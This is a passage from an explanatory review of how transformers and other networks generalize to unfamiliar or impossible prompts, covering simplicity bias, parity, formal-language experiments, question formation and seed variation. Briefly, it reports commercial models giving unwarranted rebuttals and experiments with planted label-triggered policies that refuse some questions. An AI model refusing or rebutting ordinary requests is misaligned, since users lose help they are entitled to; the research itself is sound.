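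Later work proved part of the conjecture for a related language called C-RASP. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports a proof by Huang and colleagues that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs if a C-RASP program for the task exists. The proof applies to an idealized learner, which, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), picks a transformer that fits the data perfectly while respecting a penalty that favours simple models. The theorem thus assumes a simplicity bias and shows what follows from it. It does not specify how long the training texts must be, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted version of the language, the sufficient length grows exponentially with program size.

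### Functions that depend on every token

Parity shows how much the choice of description language matters. It takes one short line of Python, so a prior based on Python programs would give it a large weight. Yet transformers have great trouble learning it on long inputs. Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, learn it easily and extend it to longer strings.

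In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the difficulty to sensitivity. For a function that takes a string of n bits and answers yes or no, the average sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. Parity has the maximum average sensitivity, n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows only like √n, and that of "what is the first bit?" is 1.

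They prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be brittle, by the following steps:

1. Attention averages over the input, so changing one bit among many has only a small effect on the numbers inside the network.
2. To make every bit count, the network must magnify these small differences, using large weights or the step that rescales the numbers in each layer (layer normalization).
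3. A tiny random change to the weights usually destroys this magnification when the input is long.
4. The network then computes a different and much less sensitive function, so its loss rises steeply.

The sensitive solution thus sits in a very narrow valley of the loss, which is hard to find by training. Less sensitive functions can have wide valleys, so to the extent that training favours wide valleys, a transformer will fill in missing cases with a function of low sensitivity.

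Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions of 10 bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs and let them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was largest with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs reached wider minima of the training loss when the labels came from the completed functions than when they came from the originals. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, who extended this beyond yes-or-no functions and found that lower sensitivity correlated with wider minima and more robust predictions.

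If this result carries over to language models, a model will tend to answer a strange prompt the way it answers familiar prompts that differ from it by only a few tokens. This is sensible if the odd token is a typo, but wrong if it is the word "not". However, the theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, to transformers that produce a single output and let every token attend to every other, whereas language models produce many outputs and attend only to earlier tokens. The theorem also describes the loss around a solution, but not how training moves through the loss landscape.

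The limit applies to answers given in one step. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the last result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that the valley then stays wide even at lengths of around 300. A post-trained model that reasons in writing before it answers may therefore generalize differently from a base model that has to answer at once.

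### How training differs from the formula

Even if networks favour simple hypotheses, the formula by Mészáros and colleagues omits several things that affect real training. It also requires a choice of programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate another with a translator program, so description lengths in the two differ by at most the translator's length. This difference can matter, though theorists often treat it as negligible. In the example above, a second language in which Stop takes 40 bits and Balance 43 would reverse the weights, and a 1,000-bit translator would allow their ratio to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Given enough data, ordinary Solomonoff prediction overcomes such a factor, but nothing overcomes it for "bba". Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" illustrate the same dependence on language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) mentions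 a remedy by Ebtekar and colleagues, who measure the length of programs that have access to all existing information. This would rule out some perverse languages, but it makes simplicity depend on what is already known.

The formula also averages over hypotheses, whereas training produces a single network. The average assigns "a" a probability of 8/9 after "bba", while a network that has learned Balance assigns it nearly 1. If training picked hypotheses in proportion to their weights, about eight in nine networks would implement Balance and the rest would implement Stop. A single network could in principle output 8/9, but the loss doesn't favor doing so.

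The order of the training texts doesn't affect the formula, since h(D) is the product of the texts' probabilities. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after each batch of text, so a different order leads to different weights, which may give different answers to unseen prompts. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the optimizer matters less than the architecture. They point out that networks generalize well even when researchers train them on all the data at once or find the weights without gradients. That evidence concerns new examples from the same source as the training data, and such examples don't distinguish Balance from Stop.

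The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a network trained on N examples adopts the hypothesis with the smallest value of

description length + N × excess loss per example

In one experiment, image classifiers learned to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. With little data, the networks relied on the digit's colour, which was easy to use but only partly reliable. With more data, they switched to its shape. In another version of the task, each image also had one of many small watermarks that revealed more about the answer than the shape did. The networks first used the shape, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

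This is the best quantitative support for the idea that networks trade simplicity against fit, though it doesn't come from language models. It is also partly circular, because Marty and colleagues measured a hypothesis's description length by how much loss the network accumulated while learning it, so "simple" here means "quick for this network to learn". Their formula predicts a switch only between hypotheses with different losses, so it rules out a switch between Balance and Stop, which have the same loss.

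### Whether the bias is Occam's razor

Goldblum and colleagues think Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, describes neural networks well and accounts for their success. Real data are highly compressible, unlike random data, so a learner that can represent almost anything but favours simple solutions should do well in many fields. As evidence, they converted tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and found that networks designed for photographs still predicted well from them.

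They also use a theorem that connects short descriptions to good predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with description length K, tested on n training examples, satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and is trained on a million examples, the last term is about 0.06 at 99% confidence, so the error on new examples is at most about 6 percentage points higher than in training. This justifies preferring short descriptions, but only for new examples from the same source as the training data, not for prompts like "bba".

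Sterkenburg is sceptical that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor at all. The proof that Solomonoff prediction succeeds requires only that every hypothesis has some weight, so it works equally well if a long program gets more weight than a short one. Every predictor also favours simplicity under some description language, so calling a network's bias "Occam's razor" is uninformative unless one specifies the language.

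The first of these objections has less force for unseen prompts, where the weights determine the answer. But the proof of the razor does not cover these prompts. No theorem shows that the shortest hypothesis is more likely to give the right continuation of "bba", and Mészáros and colleagues adopt the preference for it as a principle of rational inference.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) also provide evidence against a general razor. They found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules of thumb rather than one general procedure, although the general procedure has a much shorter program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists many studies that found a simplicity bias but cites theirs as an exception. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, which rules out many short algorithms.

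Naming a specific measure, such as RASP-L length or sensitivity, is more informative because it lets researchers make predictions about a network's behavior that could prove wrong. These measures can also disagree. Zhou and colleagues found a simple task on which RASP-L correctly predicted how transformers extrapolate, while a measure based on polynomial degree, which is closely related to sensitivity, did not. Neither measure yet helps with the news page dated 2031, since nobody knows how to write "reads like recent news" or "reads like science fiction" as a RASP-L program.

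## Experiments with prompts that break one rule of an artificial language

The rules of an artificial language, unlike those of news reporting, are short enough to write on one line, so an experimenter can work out exactly which prompts they rule out. Except for one large model at the end, the networks below started from random weights, so the test prompts cannot have appeared in any earlier training.

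### Impossible prompts and how to score them

The aⁿbⁿ language has two rules. The balance rule requires equal numbers of a's and b's, and the order rule forbids an "a" after a "b". Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on all 128 strings of this language with up to 256 letters, then tested them on all 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Only five of these prompts can begin a string of the language. They start with at least four a's and have b's in any remaining positions. The other 251 have zero probability.

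The network continues each prompt by greedy decoding, which means that it always adds the most probable token, until it produces an end mark. Mészáros and colleagues used the same prompts and judged the balance rule on the whole string. The prompt has already made the order rule impossible to satisfy, so they judged that rule on the completion alone. For the shorter prompt "abbb", the scoring works like this:

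| Completion | Whole string | Balance rule | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aa" | "abbbaa" (3 a's, 3 b's) | kept | kept |
| "abaa" | "abbbabaa" (4 a's, 4 b's) | kept | broken |
| nothing | "abbb" (1 a, 3 b's) | broken | kept |

Only the balance score measures rule extrapolation, because an empty completion or a run of one letter is enough to pass on order. A network that picks every token at random scores 15% on balance. A higher baseline is 27.5%, the score of a network that ends every text immediately, as the Stop predictor would, because 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's. A simple linear model that Mészáros and colleagues included for comparison did this and got exactly that score.

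### Equal losses with different completions

Reizinger and colleagues' figure of 43.7% for ordinary training is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds. They compare this with an untrained network, which scored zero. The result is less striking against the 27.5% for always stopping, though even the worst run beat that figure. The runs differed a good deal even though they used the same architecture and data.

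To show that the loss does not control this behaviour, the researchers trained two more sets of networks with an extra signal from strings whose first eight letters form an impossible prompt. In the harmful version, the completed string had one letter too many of one kind, and in the helpful version it had equal numbers of each kind. They penalized the network only for its predictions after the eighth letter, so it learned to continue such prompts without learning to produce them.

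| Training | Test loss | Balanced, average | Balanced, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| with harmful signal | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| with helpful signal | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses from ordinary and harmful training differ slightly, but by less than the spread between runs. However, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would ever produce the 0% network. Prompts of this kind were also no longer new to the two extra sets of networks, so only the first row measures extrapolation.

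### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues asked whether rule extrapolation is unique to transformers. They compared transformers with the linear model, the LSTM (an older recurrent network), the xLSTM (a recent extension of it) and Mamba (a newer design that also carries a running state from token to token). They trained each on six languages, with five seeds. The table shows the percentage of impossible prompts after which each network kept the remaining rule. It omits the linear model, which could not learn the languages.

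| Language | Rule to keep | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "b", then any letters with an even number of a's | even number of a's | starts with "b" | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | b's before a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | equal numbers | a's before b's | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
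| Nested brackets | [ ] match and nest | match and nest | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Brackets without nesting | [ ] match | match | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

On aⁿbⁿ, the transformer kept the balance rule most often, although its loss was slightly higher than that of the LSTM and Mamba (0.022 against 0.019). If each network left the 69 balanced prompts unchanged, then the transformer balanced about half of the other 182, the LSTM about 14% and Mamba about 3%. Mamba would then be close to the Stop predictor, and the transformer would fall between Stop and Balance.

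Relative to chance, the transformer's 19% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ is a better result than its 66% on aⁿbⁿ, because three equal counts are much harder to produce by luck than two. The test prompts for aⁿbⁿcⁿ had five letters, so none of them was balanced to begin with.

The 98% scores on brackets are less impressive than they look, because a network can get a perfect score without a separate rule for square brackets. The impossible bracket prompts begin with a stray ")", followed by "[" and a correctly matched sequence. The network only has to ignore the stray parenthesis and treat the rest as an ordinary prompt, as the Restart predictor does.

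In the first two languages, the network has to track whether the number of a's is even, a parity problem that is hard for transformers. Even on ordinary prompts, the transformer kept the parity rule in only 39% and 16% of cases, so it had not learned the rule it was supposed to extrapolate. This failure barely affected its loss, which was 0.277 on the first language, against 0.276 for the LSTM. A network that ignores parity spreads its probability over twice as many strings, which adds one bit of loss per string. Over 256 letters, that is about 0.003 nats per letter, less than the variation between the transformer's runs. Larger transformers did no better.

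The best architecture depends on the language and on how the program picks tokens. When Mészáros and colleagues drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of using greedy decoding, the LSTM performed best overall.

Two scoring choices probably make all the networks look better than they are. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest rule score and the lowest loss from each training run, and these may come from different points in the run. They also count only completions that end, which excludes those that run to the 300-token limit.

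They also gave the task to 14 people, who saw three aⁿbⁿ strings and completed five impossible beginnings such as "baa" and "bba". The volunteers balanced the letters in 42% of their valid answers. The sample is far too small to rank people against networks, but the result suggests that balancing is not the obvious answer.

A prompt that breaks a rule may have no obvious correct continuation, because the same language can be described by different rules. For example, aⁿbⁿ can also be described as the strings whose first half contains only a's and whose second half contains only b's. Completing "bba" as "bbabbb" follows the rule about the second half, but the balance score counts it as a failure. The problem is worse with natural text, because there is no agreed list of rules for deciding which ones a strange prompt has broken and which ones a good continuation should keep.

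### Which rule the networks learn first

To see how a transformer learns the aⁿbⁿ language, Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability it gave to every eight-letter string during training. At first the probability was spread roughly evenly over all 256 strings. After 600 passes through the training data, it had begun to move towards the nine strings that follow the order rule, from "bbbbbbbb" to "aaaaaaaa". By the end nearly all of it was on "aaaabbbb", the only one of the nine with equal numbers of a's and b's.

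The LSTM went through the same stages but spent less time in the middle one. Mamba favoured ordered strings even before training, and settled on the full language after about 3,000 passes. These results come from one run per architecture.

Mészáros and colleagues see a simplicity bias here, but a network would go through the same stages if it first learned whichever rule lowered the loss more. The order rule lowers it more because it excludes 247 of the 256 strings, while the balance rule alone excludes 186. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a language in which the simpler rule excludes fewer strings.

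The stages of learning also don't explain how the transformer completed "bba". It extrapolated the balance rule, which it had learned second. The simplicity of the order rule doesn't explain this either, because the prompt had already broken that rule.

### Strings longer than any in training

Far more studies test prompts that break only a limit on length. The training data cannot show whether that limit is a rule of the language. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs.

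Delétang and colleagues sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages, the lowest level, need only a fixed number of internal states. LSTMs generalized to longer inputs on regular tasks and on some tasks that require counting. Transformers failed on the tasks above the regular level, and more training data did not help. Only networks with an added memory, such as a stack, succeeded at higher levels. The reported results are the best of ten seeds, so unlucky seeds do not explain these failures. However, the networks produced the whole answer at once instead of predicting one token after another.

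The hierarchy is a poor guide to rule extrapolation, where the transformer did worst on the regular languages. For transformers and length, a better guide is whether a C-RASP program can solve the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove their guarantee for an idealized learner roughly as follows:

1. The learner sees the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. It picks a transformer that fits them exactly, can read inputs up to length n, and has nearly the lowest possible complexity penalty.
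2. If one suitable algorithm solves the task at every length, the penalty stays below some fixed bound as n grows.
3. Only a finite number of different algorithms stay below that bound.
4. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough.

From then on, the chosen transformer is correct up to length n. The last step cannot be applied to prompts like "bba", because no training string can show that an answer is wrong.

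Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program and tested whether this predicts length generalization on 125 regular languages. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length for languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after it for the others. The theory also distinguishes between languages that look almost the same, such as strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

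Yang and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best run. The successes therefore show what a transformer can learn, but not what it usually learns. The failures are strong evidence because even the best run failed. The task was also easier to score than a free completion, since the network only had to output the state of a simple machine after each letter.

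Transformers can fail to generalize on a task even when a C-RASP program for it exists. If the number of a's has a maximum, C-RASP can express parity by listing every permitted even number, yet transformers fail with a maximum of around 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the length of the program. The list grows in proportion to the maximum, and they prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in program length. A program that checks whether there are more than k a's is short because it only has to store k, and transformers generalize to longer strings almost perfectly on that task. The experiments agree with the proof, but it gives only an upper limit on the data needed, so it does not establish that parity requires that much.

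All these networks had to infer the rule from examples. *Rethinking Evaluation* tests a case where the prompt states it.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B, a post-trained model, was asked whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. The prompt told the model to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. Long lists of numbers surely occur in web text, so these prompts were at most improbable, not impossible. Because the prompt stated the correct rule, at least some failures on long inputs must come from carrying out a rule rather than identifying it.

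## Experiments with training data that two rules fit equally well

When a prompt such as "bba" breaks a rule of a language, it is often unclear what a good continuation would be. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by building training data that two known rules fit equally well, then testing the network on prompts where the rules give different answers. Each answer shows which rule the network followed.

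### Two rules for English questions

The standard example is turning an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "does", to the front. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks from scratch on pairs like this one:

"The newts do see my yak who does fly." → "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?"

A linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", gives this question. So does a hierarchical rule, "move the auxiliary of the main verb", because the "do" before "see" is both. The rules disagree if the extra clause describes the subject, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak":

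| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" |
| Move the main auxiliary | "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" |

Only the hierarchical rule gives correct English. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules but all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias towards it.

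A special token at the end of each statement marked whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. The training data contained statements like the one about the newts who don't fly, but only with the copy token, so a prompt that combined such a statement with the question token had zero probability under the training distribution.

McCoy and colleagues tested several recurrent networks, each with 100 random seeds, and checked which auxiliary came first in the question. The typical LSTM used the main auxiliary in at most 5% of cases. The GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, used it in 78% with one form of attention and 17% with another. Part of the difference came from the fixed range within which a GRU keeps its internal values, a limit with no obvious link to grammar. The limit makes counting harder, and a network that can't count has trouble tracking word positions. Removing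 it lowered the GRU's score from 78% to 54%, and adding it to the LSTM raised the LSTM's from 5% to 43%. Only networks that received each sentence's syntax tree preferred the hierarchical rule both on this task and on a second task about verb tense.

### Training length and training objective

Early studies of transformers also found a preference for the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those studies had stopped training too soon, when accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off. With much longer training, the average score on the disambiguating questions rose from under 40% to between 80% and 90%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences showed no corresponding change. Networks of medium depth learned the hierarchical rule more often than very shallow or very deep ones.

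The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. A next-token predictor receives a loss on every token, including those of the statement, whereas McCoy and colleagues' networks received one only on the output. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks. Only next-token prediction on the whole text gave strong hierarchical generalization on all five tasks, with an average of about 75% on English questions. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule with this objective, but not when the loss was only on the output.

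Ahuja and colleagues attribute hierarchical generalization to a simplicity bias. "Move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule for forming questions, but a next-token predictor also has to predict the statements, and a grammar of nested phrases may describe all the text more compactly. To test this, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for a simpler task, subject-verb agreement, and scored each on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers generalized hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and did not in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. This is only a correlation across a few small datasets, and the scores depend on which grammars the researchers thought of.

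Ahuja and colleagues also found that one network can contain both rules. They took a partly trained transformer that gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time and switched off selected attention heads (the units that pass information between positions). Switching off one set of heads left a network that always gave the hierarchical answer, and switching off another left one that never did but still handled ordinary test sentences perfectly. They could still find both subnetworks late in training, when the full network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they no longer found a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. The search used some of the disambiguating questions to choose the heads, so it may have assembled a rule that the full network does not use as a unit. However, the same search found no such subnetworks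 in networks with random weights.

### Sentences that tip the balance

The questions in this training data fit both rules, but the copied statements affect which one a transformer learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied the statements while keeping the questions the same. It found that the important statements are those with a centre-embedded clause, one that separates the subject from its verb, like "who don't fly" in the newts sentence. Without any such statements, transformers learned the linear rule with all 50 random seeds. When all the copied statements had such a clause, most transformers learned the hierarchical rule. Every network scored 100% on ordinary test sentences.

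To predict the "do" in "The newts who don't fly do", a network has to link it to "newts" across the relative clause, and a hierarchical grammar helps with that. This is probably why it matters whether the loss covers the statements.

The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed and changed how many different syntax trees they had:

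| Different syntax trees | Behaviour on disambiguating questions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule works only for sentence structures seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings up and down during training, and seeds disagree |
| 50 or more | Networks reliably settle on the hierarchical rule |

When only 1% of the statements were centre-embedded, more variety among the statements made the networks settle on the linear rule instead. Variety thus makes a network more likely to settle on some general rule, and the content of the sentences determines which one.

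These results come from artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used real speech to children, and its results were more mixed. Training on next-word prediction before question formation made LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the hierarchical rule and transformers less likely. Which rule the networks followed also varied considerably with the auxiliaries in the sentence, so they had apparently learned something about individual words that neither rule describes.

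### Runs that agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere

When two rules fit the training data equally well, two training runs that differ only in their random seed may learn different rules. In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

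On ordinary test examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The worst copies seemed to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that copies with and without this shortcut lie in separate valleys of the loss.

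Scores from such runs often fall into distinct groups rather than a continuous spread. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained next-token predictors on the question task with 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most six-layer transformers scored 100% on the disambiguating questions but some scored 0%, so an average score describes none of them. A few still followed the linear rule when all the statements favoured the hierarchical one. Three-layer transformers clustered around 70%, which suggests that they were too small to learn either rule consistently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports the same two groups among 79 transformers that all had perfect accuracy on ordinary examples.

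Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They took the base model Qwen2.5 0.5B, replaced its last layer with random weights, and trained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored close to zero. The split was not visible in the training losses, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs. With the 1.5B version, every run learned the format. The experiment shows that runs trained on real text can differ greatly even when their average losses are similar. It did not test a choice between two rules for unseen prompts, because the training data contained multiple-choice questions.

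*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found much less variation. It tests whether three seeds of a language model give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The median disagreement between the seeds was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, three runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten adopts a different rule, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three does.

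How well runs agree also depends on how much data they have. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. Larger models converged again later, but the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent tokens than on rare ones. This is consistent with chance having more influence where the data provide less evidence, but the measurements cover ordinary text, not prompts unlike any training document.

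### Tokens that reveal their role

Variety in the training data also matters in a task with no grammar. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch to complete a pattern. Each prompt has three tokens that form an example and two that start a new pattern. With words in place of their arbitrary tokens, the task looks like this:

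- "cat oak cat cup pen" → "cup", because the example has the form ABA.
- "cat oak oak cup pen" → "pen", because the example has the form ABB.

They then introduced what they call role-token bias. With full bias, half of the vocabulary appears only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. For example, "cat" and "cup" might always be A, and "oak" and "pen" always B. The network can still compare the third token with the first two, but it can also memorize each token's group and give the fourth token if the third is in the A group, and otherwise the fifth. Both rules fit all the training data.

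The test reverses the groups, as in "oak cat oak pen cup". The comparison rule gives the correct answer, "pen", while the memorized rule gives "cup". With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained with full bias failed on the reversed prompts despite close to perfect accuracy on ordinary ones. Networks with larger vocabularies generalized well at every level of bias.

A simplicity prior would predict this pattern. Memorizing the groups takes about one bit per token, or about 100 bits for the small vocabulary and 10,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The comparison rule takes the same number of bits in both cases.

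But a network could also answer the reversed prompts correctly without comparing tokens. It could choose whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third, which also gives "pen" in the reversed example. Li and Webb therefore altered the networks' internal activity at the third token to turn an ABA example into an ABB one, or the reverse. If a network represents the pattern abstractly, its answer should change to match. Without bias the answer changed in 98% of cases, but with full bias it almost never did. Full bias evidently affects how a network solves the task even when its answers are correct.

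The architecture mattered surprisingly little. Vocabulary size and bias affected a plain network without attention in much the same way as they affected the transformers, although the plain network took about twice as long to train.

### Fine-tuning data with more than one reading

Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous in the same way, and the candidate rules may be much broader. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical answers that follow an 1880 textbook. Both "use this textbook for medical questions" and "answer as someone living in 1880" fit the data. The two rules give different answers when a user asks about something else, such as the current year.

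Betley and colleagues (2025) call the unexpected, broad outcome "weird generalization", and give the example of a model that takes on a nineteenth-century persona. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test for such a persona with 81 questions, including "What year is it right now?" and "Where should someone go if they fall seriously ill?". The paper also lists seven forbidden keywords, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution", presumably to stop the training data from naming the period outright.

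The same fine-tuning data can have narrow or broad effects on a model, depending on the training that came before it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines fine-tuning under a prefix, which is text placed before the prompt to set up a particular persona. Fine-tuning under a prefix affected the model's behaviour more broadly if researchers had already fine-tuned its default persona.

Commercial models also seem to use trained behaviours in the wrong contexts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for prompts that cause this in post-trained models, then tested 20 rewordings of each prompt. The rate of unwarranted rebuttals ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3. The failures therefore persist across rewordings, but these rates don't measure how common they are in everyday use, because the search selected prompts that cause them.

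### Models built as mixtures of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied such failures under controlled conditions in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built models that from the start contain several competing rules, which they call policies. A policy named Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses the same questions when they are labelled "Distribution: B", while a policy named Bob does the opposite.

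The experiment had two steps:

1. They fine-tuned the post-trained model Gemma 3 1B on equal numbers of responses from Alice and Bob. The model then began about half its responses with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob".
2. They continued with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, with a reward for each correct answer. The reward ignored the name.

After the second step, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model had not lost the ability to answer B questions, since they were the same questions with another label. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

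The mathematics is simple if training changes only the weights of the policies. Let policy i have weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax, as token probabilities do, the score behind each weight changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

so policies with above-average rewards gain weight. If Alice earns 0.6, Bob earns 0 and each has a weight of 0.5, then R is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate.

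Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, whichever of the two starts with more weight gains weight faster, so the ratio between their weights keeps growing. Training therefore amplifies the initial preference between them, even though they earn the same reward.

Their experiment with dates fits this result. They used three policies that answer questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones, and mixed them in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5% respectively. Then they applied reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these questions, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The 2025 policy started with three times the weight of the 2026 policy and ended with 81% of the total, more than four times the weight of the 2026 policy. Further training on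 2026 questions shifted the model to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered them.

The construction also worked with twenty policies, and the Alice and Bob experiment gave similar results on models with up to 27 billion parameters. In every case, the researchers planted the policies and labeled them clearly. The experiments show that a model can do well in training and fail completely elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training leads to this.

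### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments show which of several interpretations of the training data a pretrained model adopts most easily, but they provide much less evidence about what a network would learn from random weights. A pretrained model can take on a nineteenth-century persona after a small amount of fine-tuning because its pretraining data included nineteenth-century texts. A network with random weights would have to learn that persona from the new data.

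The test prompts also differ in how new they are. "What year is it right now?" is new only relative to the fine-tuning data, since pretraining text surely contains the question many times and the model already had an answer to it before fine-tuning. The experiments on question formation and token roles used prompts that the networks had never seen in any training, so they are better evidence about zero-probability prompts, though they used small networks and artificial data.

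Fine-tuning results also depend on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed was about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. A surprising result from a single run may therefore be due as much to the seed as to the training data.

### Data diversity, rule simplicity, scale or chance

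The evidence is strongest for data diversity, because researchers varied it directly in two very different tasks and the networks' answers changed. But greater diversity only makes memorization less likely. Simplicity better explains which general rule replaces it, if one measures a rule's simplicity for the whole training text and not just for the task under test.

The evidence on scale is mixed. Larger networks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments followed a rule more consistently, but not always the same rule, and Murty and colleagues' deepest networks did worse than those of medium depth. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tested six pretrained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Given ten labelled examples in the prompt, the models classified English and Italian sentences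 more accurately when the grammar was hierarchical than when it depended on word positions, such as always putting "doesn't" in a fixed place. The gap was wider in larger models. But all six models had been trained on vast amounts of ordinary, hierarchical language, so the result may reflect their training data rather than a preference that comes with size.

Chance matters most when the data give some support to both rules, or when they are too varied to memorize but not varied enough for the model to learn a general rule. Its role in the largest models is unknown, because training such a model dozens of times with different seeds would cost too much.

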